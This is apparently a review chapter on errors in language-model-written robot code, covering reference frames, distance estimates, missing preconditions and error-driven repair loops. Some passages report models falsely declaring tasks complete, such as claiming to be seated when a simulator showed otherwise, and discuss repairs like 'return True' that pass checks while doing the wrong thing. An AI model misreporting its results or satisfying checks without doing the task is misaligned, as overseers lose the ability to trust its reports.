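Linguists distinguish three main frames of reference. As *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) describes them, the *relative* frame is based on the observer's viewpoint, the *intrinsic* frame on the reference object's own front and back, and the *absolute* frame on fixed directions such as north. The labelled axes in LARG² work like an absolute frame. Without labels, either of the other two frames may apply. If a cat is to the right of a cow that faces the camera, the cat appears on the right of the image in the relative frame and on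 the left in the intrinsic one.

Premsri and Kordjamshidi gave three language models descriptions of this kind, asked where the cat was from the camera's viewpoint, and accepted either answer. For animals and other objects that have a front but cannot contain things, Qwen2-72B adopted the relative frame in 67% to 97% of cases, depending on which of four prompting methods they used. Llama3-70B did so in 48% to 59% of cases. GPT-4o ranged from 26% to 84%, so changing only the prompting method could reverse its usual reading. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A programmer who relies on a model's unstated default has no guarantee that it will stay the same when the prompt or model changes.

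When interpreting images, models often default to the camera's view. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "find the plant right of the sofa" when the sofa faces the observer. The sofa's right is then the observer's left, so a robot that assumes the wrong frame of reference goes to the wrong plant. The researchers trained their model to describe the scene in both frames, which shows that the instruction is ambiguous but doesn't determine which plant the user wanted.

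Established benchmarks can also omit the reference frame. *ARS* (2026), which presents a system that scores robot behaviour for training, reports that a mug-placement task in the LIBERO-Long benchmark uses "left" and "right" without saying whose. For its comparison, the paper gave every system a note stating that the directions were the robot's and listing the matching directions in the image. Without the note, a system could have lost marks for a reasonable reading of the task.

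Other developers write the conversion into the prompt. In *MotorMind* (2026), "left" in an instruction means the left of the fixed camera's image, while "left" in the model's answer means positive y in the frame of the robot's base. The prompt includes a warning that the two may differ. *VoLo* (2026) uses a front camera, which reverses left and right, as well as front and back, from the robot's perspective. Its prompt requires the model to convert any direction in the instruction once, find the object, and from then on describe it by appearance, such as "the grey container next to the red block". This is a sensible way to identify an object because it removes directions from all later steps, but a description of an object can't replace coordinates when the robot has to put something down at an empty spot.

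### Left and right in text and in images

Among tests of newer models, the closest to writing a goal function is *Grid Spatial Understanding*, in which Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) gave models positions on a grid only as text. In the simplest navigation tasks, the directions stay fixed to the axes, so "left" always means a smaller x. In harder ones, the directions turn with an imagined walker, so "forward" means something different after each turn. Each test had 100 items, and the prompt for the navigation tasks included one worked example.

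| Model | Describe a route, fixed directions | Describe a route, directions turn with the walker | Locate one object relative to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 59% | 15% | 47 |
| Qwen-72b | 100% | 47% | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 67% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 93 |

The percentages count fully correct routes, while the last column scores how well the spatial words in the answer match the correct ones, from 0 to 100. Weaker models mixed up their axes, and one wrote that it was facing −Y with +Y to its right, which is impossible because those directions are opposite. Larger models sometimes calculated a new heading correctly and then didn't use it in the next step. The model that wrote LARG²'s code is older than all of these, and its errors in d08 and d26 look like errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro now mostly avoids. That result comes from one strong model on short problems that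 state the frame, and the study doesn't show what the model would do with an unlabelled range.

Many models reversed front and back when locating one object relative to another. They described a target between the viewer and the reference object as "behind" it, a position English speakers usually call "in front". *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) describes the English convention as a relative frame with a reflected coordinate system, where the side of a tree nearest the viewer is its front, but left and right stay as the viewer sees them. A robot that follows the models' usage could put a cup on the far side of a bottle when the user wanted it on the near side.

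Images make the problem harder, because the model has to find the objects and their orientations before it can work out a direction. *LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, matched people only on the two simplest of its synthetic tasks. The gap between models and people has narrowed for questions asked from the camera's viewpoint, but much less for questions asked from other viewpoints.

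*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, and Claude Sonnet 5 at two levels of reasoning effort. On one benchmark, these models answered 80% to 84% of questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 56% from the viewpoint of a person or object in the scene, and to between 46% and 53% from that of an imagined observer. Raising Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning effort increased its accuracy from 43% to 48% for people and objects but reduced it from 49% to 46% for imagined observers.

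Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters to draw the reference object's front, left and up directions on the picture before answering. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 54% for the viewpoints of people and objects and from 45% to 56% for those of imagined observers, but fell from 80% to 74% for the camera's viewpoint. When they rotated the drawn axes by 90°, accuracy for imagined observers dropped by 8 percentage points, which suggests that the model was using the axes to answer.

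A model can also answer correctly in one frame without understanding the scene. *FrameEvidence* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of three questions about the same two objects in the same images, one from the camera's direction, one from an object's direction and one along an axis of the scene. At least two of the three correct answers differed, so a model couldn't get all three right by repeating one answer. GPT-5.6 answered all three correctly in at most 5 of 48 groups, and Claude Fable 5.1 in at most 3. Random guessing would succeed in about 1 group in 64. One person answered 98.4% of a sample of the benchmark's questions correctly.

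These scores probably understate what the models can do. Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 at low reasoning effort and limited Claude Fable 5.1 to 32 output tokens, which leaves little room to work through a change of viewpoint. But another benchmark shows the same weakness. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0 overall against 87.8 for people, and the gap between people and the best model was widest on questions about perspective, at 51 points.

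### Distances between objects

Recent models are much better at judging where objects are in relation to one another than how far apart they are. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) includes a test of 500 spatial questions from 20 scenes. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93% of the questions about relative position, 98% about height and 92% about depth, but only 27% about distance. GPT-5 scored 18% on distance, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33%. There were only about 84 questions of each type, so the difference between 27% and 33% is about five answers, which is too small a gap for ranking the models. All three are far too unreliable to place objects "10 cm apart" by visual estimate.

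*Metric-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern with single indoor images that came with a few known measurements. Models estimated depth well but were weak on distances between objects. This may be because depth involves only one object and the camera, whereas the distance between two objects requires locating both in a common frame.

A program can calculate distances for the model. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.46 out of 1 for accuracy on distances in indoor videos. The researchers then gave a model tools that locate each object, convert the positions to a common coordinate frame and calculate the distance between the objects' surfaces. When the tools received the true object positions, the score rose to 0.94, only 0.03 below a fixed script using the same tools, so the model operated them almost perfectly. A real robot would do worse because its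 camera doesn't provide true positions.

Robot code already has this advantage, provided that the model calculates its coordinates instead of writing down plausible ones. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) asked models from the Qwen and Gemma families to place objects in rooms. If the prompt put an object against a particular wall, the coordinates were usually near that wall. But every coordinate in the generated kitchens was a multiple of 5 cm, and neither model kept all objects inside the room under any of five sets of instructions. Under one set, Qwen put 26% of the objects outside. The researchers conclude that the models imitated the way people usually write coordinates and did not calculate them from the stated limits.

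The fixed x and y values in LARG²'s printed functions are also all multiples of 5 cm. Programmers like round numbers too, so this isn't a fault in itself, but a reader can't tell from a hard-coded number how the model arrived at it. For the task of lifting a cube 15 cm above the table, gpt-3.5-turbo defined the minimum height as 0.82 and added 0.15 to it. A reader can check that line against the instruction, and if the table changes, only the first number has to change.

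## Forgotten preconditions and actions in the wrong order

A program can get every direction and distance right and still fail because it performs its actions in the wrong order or leaves one out. Most robot actions have *preconditions*, which must hold for the action to work, and *effects*, the changes the action makes. To pick up an apple, a robot must be near it and have an empty gripper. Afterwards the gripper is full, so the robot can't pick up anything else until it puts the apple down.

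Suppose a program performs the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from a starting state $s_0$, and let $s_i$ be the state after action $a_i$. The sequence is executable if $s_{i-1}$ satisfies the preconditions of $a_i$ for every $i$. To complete the task, the final state and the steps leading to it must also meet the requirements in the instruction.

None of these states appears in the code. Anyone who wants to know what the gripper holds on line 9 has to work it out from lines 1 to 8, and a model that writes the whole program in advance has to do the same without seeing the robot. These fragments each contain a typical mistake:

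```python
# "Bring me the apple and the banana"
pick("apple")
pick("banana")                   # the gripper still holds the apple

# "Throw the can in the bin"
pick("can")
open_gripper()                   # the can falls here
go_to("bin")

# "Ask Bob if he wants tea, then come back and tell me"
go_to("Bob's office")
answer = ask("Bob", "Would you like tea?", ["yes", "no"])
say("Bob's answer: " + answer)   # the robot is still with Bob
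```

Picking up the banana violates a precondition, so a primitive that checks the gripper can report the error. Dropping the can violates no precondition, because a gripper can open anywhere. Ying and colleagues call this mistake Disorder. The tea program should have begun with `start = get_current_location()`. Without that line, the program has no record of where "back" is by the time the robot has Bob's answer.

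### Checking the route as well as the answer

A test that checks only the final answer can miss such mistakes. Hu and colleagues give the example "Check how many conference rooms have no markers". If the right number is two, a program that says "two" without visiting any room passes. A second test building with a different number would catch a program that always says "two". But many instructions also specify where something has to happen, and the final message doesn't show where it happened.

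Their benchmark, RoboEval, therefore checks the whole execution trace. It has 16 tasks with five paraphrases each, and each model wrote 4,000 programs, 50 for each of the 80 prompts. In one task, the robot must go to every office, ask anyone there to choose between a cupcake, a ham sandwich, a donut and beef jerky, and come back and report how many people chose something savoury.

Each task also comes with several starting worlds (four for the snack task). A world specifies the rooms, the objects in them, the objects the robot can pick up, and each person's location and scripted answers. The simulator runs the generated Python but replaces each primitive with simple bookkeeping. For example, `go_to` changes the robot's recorded location, and `ask` returns the scripted answer of the person there. The same program can leave a different trace in each world, and each world has its own rule for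 what counts as correct.

Take the earlier example of inviting Alice to lunch. Let $g$ stand for going to her office, $a$ for asking about lunch and $s$ for telling her where to meet, while $\text{yes}$ and $\text{no}$ are her possible answers. *Linear temporal logic* is a standard notation for statements about sequences. It includes the operators $\mathbf{N}$ ("at the next step"), $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some point from now on") and $\mathbf{G}$ ("at every step from now on"). With brackets added for clarity, the rule is

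$$g \land \mathbf{N}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\,a \land ((\text{yes} \land \mathbf{N}\,\mathbf{F}\,s) \lor (\text{no} \land \mathbf{N}\,\mathbf{G}\,\lnot s))\,]$$

The inner brackets cover her two answers. The robot must eventually tell her where to meet if she says yes, and must never tell her if she says no.

Hu and colleagues considered such formulas tedious and error-prone to write, so they devised a simpler language and created a separate world for each of Alice's answers. In the rules below, `tr` is the trace, and `AfterFirst(g)` returns the part of the trace after the first occurrence of `g`.

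```
If Alice says yes:
    tr.AfterFirst(g).AfterFirst(a).Exists(s)

If Alice says no:
    not tr.AfterFirst(g).AfterFirst(a).Exists(s)
    and tr.AfterFirst(g).Exists(a)
```

The last line matters because a robot that did nothing at all would satisfy the line before it. Applying both rules to a correct program and three faulty ones shows why a single world is not enough:

| What the program does in Alice's office | If she says yes | If she says no |
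|---|---|---|
| Asks, then invites her only if she said yes | passes | passes |
| Asks, then invites her whatever she said | passes | fails |
| Asks, and never invites her | fails | passes |
| Invites her, then asks | fails | passes |

Every faulty program passes in one of the two worlds. Testing in both worlds still misses some errors. Suppose the robot invites Alice as soon as it arrives, then asks whether she wants lunch, and repeats the invitation if she says yes. This program passes both rules, although when Alice doesn't want lunch, it sends her to the lobby before finding out.

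Hu and colleagues also found that models did badly on four tasks that require common sense, such as knowing that beef jerky is savoury. To find out whether common sense was the problem, they dropped every check except those on the reasoning itself, so a program no longer had to visit the offices to pass. Scores mostly rose, which indicates that a test of the reasoning alone would have accepted many programs that didn't do the job.

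### How the models of 2023 failed

The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Code Llama and StarCoder, all now long out of date. GPT-4 wrote at least one correct program for 79 of the 80 prompts, while StarCoder did so for only 41. Hu and colleagues sorted the failures into the Python errors, robot execution errors and task completion errors described earlier.

Most of the Python errors from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were undefined variables, while PaLM 2 and Code Llama often misused data types and StarCoder's programs tended to get stuck in loops. Code Llama and StarCoder, which specialise in code, generally made fewer Python errors than the others despite being smaller.

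Robot execution errors had six causes: driving to a place that doesn't exist, picking up an object that doesn't exist, picking up an object with a full gripper, putting one down with an empty gripper, asking a question where nobody is present, and asking a question without offering any answers to choose from. Invented places and objects accounted for most of these errors in three of the models. GPT-3.5 invented fewer, but its code often didn't account for what the gripper held or where people were. The description of `pick` given to the models states that the robot can hold only one object at a time.

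| Model | Invented places and objects, as a share of robot execution errors | Speaking in the wrong place, or a wrong first or last action, as a share of task completion errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.7% | 95.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 67.7% | 66.9% |
| Code Llama | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| StarCoder | 80.5% | 76.0% |

These are shares of each model's failures, so GPT-4's 100% doesn't mean that it failed often. Actions in the wrong order were much rarer than missing ones. They had a separate category, which can include only failures outside the last column. That leaves none for GPT-4 and at most a third for any model.

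Most of the failures in the last column come from the phrase "Come back and tell me". The models failed on this instruction more often than on any other, usually because the program had not recorded the robot's starting place. Some programs then sent the robot to a made-up destination, such as a kitchen that the prompt never mentioned in a task about grilled cheese. The problem disappeared when the instruction named the place, as in "return to the mail room". The models could evidently write code for the return trip, but they left out the step of recording the starting place when the instruction only implied it.

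Small changes in wording mattered elsewhere too. Replacing "ask him about his available ingredients" with "inquire about his available ingredients" seemed to make some code models worse at calling the `ask` primitive. Only the original wording contains the function's name. The best and worst of a task's five paraphrases often had very different scores, so a benchmark with only one phrasing per task could have ranked the models differently.

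Later models have done somewhat better on the same tasks. *Robo-Instruct* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4.5 wrote a correct program 88% of the time, GPT-4 86%, and the smallest version of Code Llama 39%. Another 38% of Code Llama's programs stopped with an error, and about 22% ran to the end but did the wrong thing.

### Facts in the prompt that models ignored

Some models also wrote code that contradicted facts stated in the prompt. Chen and Huang ran the pouring experiment mentioned earlier with GPT-3.5, Bard and LLaMA-2, using a 25 ml measuring cylinder and a 500 ml beaker. Interpretation errors included undefined names, bad syntax, missing imports and missing set-up code for the Robot Operating System, the software that connects the robot's components. Chen and Huang divided execution errors into *factual errors*, in which the code contradicts information in the prompt,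 and *physical errors*, such as an unnecessary step that ruins the task.

Of the 30 programs, 29 contained factual errors and 28 contained physical ones. The prompt listed the dimensions of every container, but one program used different numbers:

| Dimension | Prompt | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Height of cylinder | 15.5 cm | 6.5 cm |
| Radius of cylinder | 2.5 cm | 1.25 cm |
| Height of beaker | 12 cm | 25 cm |
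| Radius of beaker | 5.5 cm | 6.5 cm |

The robot was meant to grip the cylinder at its midpoint, which is 7.75 cm above the table. The height in the code would put the midpoint at 3.25 cm. Chen and Huang describe these numbers as fabricated, but the model may have copied the beaker's radius from the worked example in their prompt, which uses a 1-litre beaker with a radius of 6.5 cm and labels it "500mL" in a comment.

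Their example of a physical error is a mistake in the order of actions. The `pour` primitive already moves the arm to the beaker and tilts the cylinder. After calling it, the program moves the arm to the beaker again and opens the gripper, releasing the cylinder there. It then moves the arm to the cylinder's original position and opens the empty gripper.

After concluding that the models were "forgetful", Chen and Huang changed the prompt in two ways. They provided a function that looks up an object's dimensions, so the model no longer had to copy numbers from the text. They also reminded the model in the request just to call `pour` and to put the cylinder back on the table before opening the gripper. Each model then wrote ten more programs.

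| Model | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after | Factual and physical errors before | Factual and physical errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Bard | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 20 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 18 | 3 |

Bard's score comes from the list of individual trials. The text of the paper gives 70%.

The remedies also made the remaining failures easier to notice. Originally, only five of the 30 programs contained an interpretation error. Afterwards, 12 did, including every program that still failed. Errors that Python or the robot's software would report had mostly replaced silent ones.

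It is less clear how far these remedies generalise. The experiment covered one task, and the added reminders addressed specific mistakes in the first 30 programs. Someone with a new task wouldn't know which reminders to write. A general instruction to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not help. The lookup function is more promising because it would work for any task that depends on the stored dimensions.

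### Sequencing errors in newer models

When the preconditions are written down, recent models are far better than older ones at ordering actions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 planning problems in a formal language that lists every action's preconditions and effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planning program, which solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. Replacing all meaningful names with random strings only reduced Gemini's total to 231, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar words.

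Robot instructions rarely come with such a list, and models still make mistakes when they have to supply the missing facts. In a simulated kitchen, *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) found plans that failed at the first step because the model had not stated that the robot's hand was empty. Other plans used a table without first moving the robot to it, or put bread on chicken that wasn't cooked yet. The simulator reported all these violations.

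Models can also leave out a return trip that an instruction implies. Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning for General Purpose Service Robots*, tested three models on 100 household commands. For "Take the cola on the table and pass it to me", one plan has the robot drive to the table, find the cola, grasp it and call `Pass()` without returning to the user, so the robot lets go of the can at the table.

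Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced successful plans for 81% of the commands when one long prompt contained the rules for every kind of task, and for 88% when the prompt contained only the rules for the relevant kind. Two small models that can run on a laptop improved much more, from 7% to 33% and from 17% to 54%. The researchers identified the kind of task themselves, so a complete system that had to do this would probably score lower. Sonnet's successful plans with the long prompt often left out required intermediate steps but still passed the format checks.

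Models that choose one action at a time have an advantage over models that write a whole program in advance, because they can see the result of each action before choosing the next. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, tested GPT-6 Astra in this way on tasks such as counting repetitions and remembering where hidden objects are. It succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes. In 23 of the 63 failures, it pushed a cube and either closed the gripper or kept holding the stick it had used, then declared the task complete, although the benchmark requires an open gripper at the end.

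It is debatable whether the model forgot a final action here. In all 23 cases, it correctly described how the demonstration had moved the cube, and in at least one the cube appeared centred on its target. Someone watching might well have thought the task was finished.

Keeping track of changes in the world seems to be harder than putting actions in order. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failed episodes of the small model GPT-5.4-mini. Errors in the action sequence, such as placing an object before opening its container, were uncommon. In three of the four task groups, the model failed mainly because it did not use earlier evidence properly, for example by relying on an object's old location after the object had moved.

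Actions in a logically correct order can still fail physically. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer first, but the open drawer then blocked access to the bowl. In another task, the robot's hand bumped an open drawer and pushed it towards its closed position, undoing a precondition the model had already met. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 33% of episodes that required long sequences of dependent steps, compared with 73% of those that tested understanding of the task. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to sequencing alone.

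*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on tasks that require planning, with results ranging from 19% to 80%. None of the ten completed any of the eight tasks in which a simulated body had to sit down. On one of them, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek issued the command to sit, reported that they were seated and stopped, but the simulator's check showed that they were not. In another test, each episode set five goals in a row. Claude Fable reached the first goal in seven or eight of its ten episodes and never reached the third, while GPT-6 Astra reached the third in seven.

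As models improve, fewer of their programs crash, so silent errors can make up a larger share of the remaining failures. *ASPERA* (2025) tested programs for digital assistants and found that, among both OpenAI's and Google's models, the more capable versions had a larger share of failures in which the program ran without crashing but did the wrong thing. Crashes can also hide silent errors, since programs that crashed were often still wrong after the researchers fixed the crash by hand. Huang and colleagues saw much the same with robots. Of 65 episodes in which generated code raised an error, 62 later ran code without one, but only three completed the task.

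## Correction loops driven by error messages

The auto-correction loop in LARG² responds only to error messages and stops as soon as the code runs. It therefore misses silent errors, and a repair can turn a visible error into a silent one.

### The loop in LARG²

The loop that Perez and colleagues built has five steps:

1. Run the function on placeholder inputs, which stand in for real data.
2. Catch any exception that Python raises.
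3. Keep only the last part of the error report, which gives the most recent error.
4. Send the model a request to fix the error, together with the error text and the code of the function.
5. Run the new version, and repeat until a version runs without an exception.

In the first printed example, a reward function combined numbers stored in the graphics card's memory with numbers in the main processor's memory. PyTorch, the library that handles the calculations, stopped with an error message reporting that the data was on two devices when all of it should have been on one. This error is easy to repair because the message identifies the fault and implies the remedy.

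The loop can also catch a mismatch between a generated function and the program that calls it. For the instruction "Take the cube and put it close to the robot arm", the prompt specified a reward function with five inputs, and the calling program passes five. gpt-3.5-turbo wrote a function that takes six, so Python would raise a `TypeError` at the first call. The loop catches this only if its placeholder inputs match what the calling program will pass. If it creates a placeholder for each input in the generated function, it supplies all six and the mismatch goes undetected until training begins.

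Placeholder inputs have no expected answer, so a goal function that returns the left edge for "right edge" passes on the first round, and the model never receives a request to change it.

### A repair that leaves the cube in the wrong place

The second printed example shows the limits of the loop more clearly. The task was to "nest a cube in the top right corner of the table". Without its imports and comments, the model's first version reads:

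```python
def generate_goal_pose() -> Tuple[Tensor]:
    x = random.uniform(0, 0.7)
    y = random.uniform(0, 0.4)
    z = 0.82
    return (torch.tensor([x, y, z]),)
```

This code runs, but it failed a check that the returned value was a single element of shape 3, meaning one set of three coordinates. The outer brackets and the comma in the last line put the coordinates inside a one-member tuple, a type of Python container.

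The prompt was partly to blame because its signature specified a tuple, the comment underneath specified a plain tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers), and a later line instructed the model to leave the signature unchanged. The prompt's opening lines also described a different task, which called for three cubes in a right-angled triangle.

The smallest repair removes the container:

```python
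    return torch.tensor([x, y, z])
```

This version would pass the check and end the loop, but it still sends the cube to the wrong place. The error message included the returned position, (0.5821, 0.1927, 0.8200), but did not mark it as wrong because the check compared only the shape. In the labelled frame of the other LARG² prompts, a y of 0.1927 is on the left half of the table. The point is 55 cm from (0.65, −0.35, 0.82), which the same model returned for the top right corner when the prompt labelled the axes.

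Further rounds could not have supplied the axis labels missing from this prompt, since an error report describes what happened when the code ran, and the labels describe the table. Even if positive y had meant right, the code would rarely have hit the corner. It draws x from a range of 0.7 m and y from a range of 0.4 m, so the chance of landing within 10 cm of the far end of both is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.7} \times \frac{0.1}{0.4} = \frac{1}{28}$$

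*From Failing to Passing* (2026) makes the same distinction for code generation in general. A test may fail because the code implements the specification incorrectly, or because the specification led the model to read it differently from the developer. Most repair methods change only the code. The paper's method also rewrites the specification, where the missing labels belong.

### Code that runs and code that is right

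Perez and colleagues also tested StarCoder on their 32 goal-function tasks. After the correction loop, four of its functions (12.5%) ran, and only one of those (3.1% of the 32) returned valid goals. Four functions are too few to reliably estimate how often a function that runs is also right, but they show that a function can get through the loop without returning a valid goal.

The StarCoder function described earlier, in which `check_valid` contains only comments, illustrates how this can happen. Python reports an error when a function contains only comments. The model might respond by adding `pass`, the Python instruction to do nothing. The function would then return no value, which Python treats as false, and the surrounding code would keep drawing random points forever because none would count as valid. That raises no exception, so only a time limit would reveal it. Alternatively, the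 model might add `return True`. Once the table's limits were filled in, the program would finish at once and, unlike the version with `pass`, get through the loop, even though it would accept every point, including points the arm cannot reach.

### What retrying does to silent errors

The simplest correction loop discards any program that fails visibly and has the model write a new one. It accepts the first program that runs without a visible failure, and stops after $n$ attempts if there is none. Let $a$ be the share of generated programs that are correct, $e$ the share that fail visibly and $s$ the share that are silently wrong, so that $a + e + s = 1$.

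The loop reaches attempt $k$ only if the previous $k-1$ programs all failed visibly, which has probability $e^{k-1}$. The probability that it ends with a correct program is therefore

$$a\,(1 + e + e^2 + \dots + e^{n-1}) = \frac{a\,(1-e^n)}{1-e} = \frac{a\,(1-e^n)}{a+s}$$

By the same argument, it ends with a silently wrong program with probability

$$\frac{s\,(1-e^n)}{a+s}$$

and with no usable program with probability $e^n$. The table shows the results for $a = 0.5$, $e = 0.3$ and $s = 0.2$.

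| Attempts allowed | Correct | Silently wrong | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |

Out of 100 tasks, 30 would fail visibly with a single attempt. Allowing four attempts turns about 21 of those into successes and 8 into silent errors. Retrying gives the user more programs that run, but the share of them that are silently wrong stays at $s/(a+s)$, or 29% here, however many attempts the loop makes.

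Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of a silent error. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a visible failure costs nothing and a silent error costs $c$. The expected value of a task is then

$$(a - cs)\,\frac{1-e^n}{a+s}$$

The number of attempts affects the size of this value but not its sign. With the shares above, it is positive if $c$ is below 2.5, so retrying is worthwhile, at least if the attempts themselves use few resources. If $c$ is above 2.5, for example because the robot is carrying hot soup rather than a cube, each extra attempt makes the expected outcome worse, and it would be better not to run unchecked programs at all.

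Better detection helps more than extra attempts. If a new check detects half of the silent errors, $e$ rises to 0.4 and $s$ falls to 0.1. Four attempts then give 81% correct and 16% silently wrong programs, a better result than unlimited retries give with the old check.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and have the same shares, and that the check never rejects a correct program. But a model often repeats its mistake when it receives the same prompt again. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so the formula applies to individual tasks, not to benchmark averages.

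### Retrying with a simulator

Hu and colleagues tested this kind of retrying with the five models in their RoboEval benchmark. Their symbolic simulator runs each program before it reaches the robot. If the simulator reports a Python error or a robot execution error, the system requests a new program, up to 2, 4, 8 or 100 retries.

The simulator has no information about where people and movable objects are, or how people will answer questions. The system runs each program five times, keeping the known rooms fixed and filling in the rest at random each time. An error that appears in only one in five of these random worlds has a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) of not appearing in any of the five runs.

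All five models produced more correct programs as the limit rose. But PaLM 2, Code Llama and StarCoder never produced a runnable program for some tasks, so for those tasks $e$ was effectively 1 and more attempts did not help.

This check covers more than the one in LARG². The simulator tracks the gripper, so it rejects a program that tries to pick up a second object while holding one, an error that placeholder inputs would not reveal. It doesn't reject task completion errors, because it has no rules for a new instruction. For example, a program that gives the right answer in the wrong room passes on its first attempt.

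Retrying can also hide the common mistake with "come back and tell me". After the simulator rejects a program that returns to a kitchen that doesn't exist, the next program might return to a lobby that does, and the simulator would accept it even if the user is waiting in an office.

### How repair differs from a new attempt

LARG² shows the model its failed code and the error message, so the next program isn't an independent draw. Let $r_a$ be the probability that a repair turns a visibly failing program into a correct one, and $r_s$ the probability that it produces a silently wrong one. After one round, the shares of correct and silently wrong programs are

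$$a + e\,r_a \qquad \text{and} \qquad s + e\,r_s$$

Repair produces more correct programs than a new attempt if $r_a$ is greater than $a$. This is likely when the reported fault is the only one, such as a misspelled name in an otherwise correct program. It is unlikely when the program also contains a silent error, because a small repair leaves that error in place. In the top right corner example, removing the container leaves y on the wrong side, whereas a new program might choose a negative y by luck. The robot experiments of Huang and colleagues suggest that programs with a reported fault often contain a silent error too, since the models nearly always got past a code error but rarely completed the task.

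In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) directly compared repair with new attempts, testing three small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) on Python exercises. İşcan selected 290 model-exercise pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed the feedback tests, then allowed each method four more attempts. A solution counted only if it also passed a second set of tests not shown in the prompt.

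New attempts without any feedback solved 26 of the 290. When the prompt included the model's failed code but not what had gone wrong, the models solved 8. Adding facts from running the code brought the total back to 26. Seeing the failed code therefore appears to have hurt these models' performance, and the facts about the failure only offset that. The equal totals do not prove that the two methods are equally good, and larger models may make better use of their failed code.

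### Which errors a loop can repair

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemini families up to five attempts at each of a series of ordinary programming exercises, with an error report after each failed attempt. Repair raised every model's score, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval (164 Python exercises) and by 16 to 30 points on 257 exercises from another set. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds of repair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rose from 86.6% to 95.7% on HumanEval after one round and reached only 96.3% after three more.

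The models repaired about 77% of name errors, such as undefined variables, but only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but gives a wrong answer. In this experiment, the benchmark's own tests detected the wrong answers and triggered the repairs. A loop that reacts only to crashes, like the one LARG² runs before its functional test, would repair none of these errors because a wrong answer doesn't crash the program.

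*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) used harder problems, the 32 from the programming practice website LeetCode that four models had failed most often. It allowed ten rounds in Python and in Java. After a wrong answer, the model received the test input, the expected output and its program's output. The table gives the share of errors that the models fixed.

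| Error | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not compile | none occurred | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Code crashes | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong answer | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Code is too slow | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |

An error counts as "fixed" here if the next version passed more tests, which means many of these repairs were partial. Zhang and Kothari conclude that crashes are among the easiest errors to fix, but their figures support this only for Python. The Java figure is based on 17 crashes, ten of them from a single model that fixed none.

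Wrong answers were by far the most common error, and the models left about two-thirds of them unfixed even when given the expected output. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fixed between 52% and 60% of wrong answers, against 24% to 31% for the other two. All four models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But robot code seldom comes with an expected output to send back to the model. If a program for "move the cube to the right edge" returns y = 0.4, someone first has to work out that y should have been close to −0.4.

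Extra repair rounds help little when the model lacks information. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), a model added error-handling code to existing programs, with up to four rounds of repair after failed compilations or tests. Most successful repairs came in the first round. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 84% of tasks with a basic prompt, and on 96% with a prompt that gave more context about the program. The error reports did not make up for the missing context, and they could not have supplied the missing labels in LARG² either.

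Developers often limit the number of rounds for this reason. *SAFEdit* (2026), a system for editing code, stops after three. The paper cites earlier research in which further rounds brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse, because the model fitted its code too closely to the tests in the loop.

### Who supplies the diagnosis

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026), a study of how much each extra round of repair helps, reports that surveys have found the success of self-correction to depend strongly on the source of the feedback. Python can report an undefined name automatically, but someone has to work out that a robot opened its gripper too early, unless a reference test or a camera image shows it.

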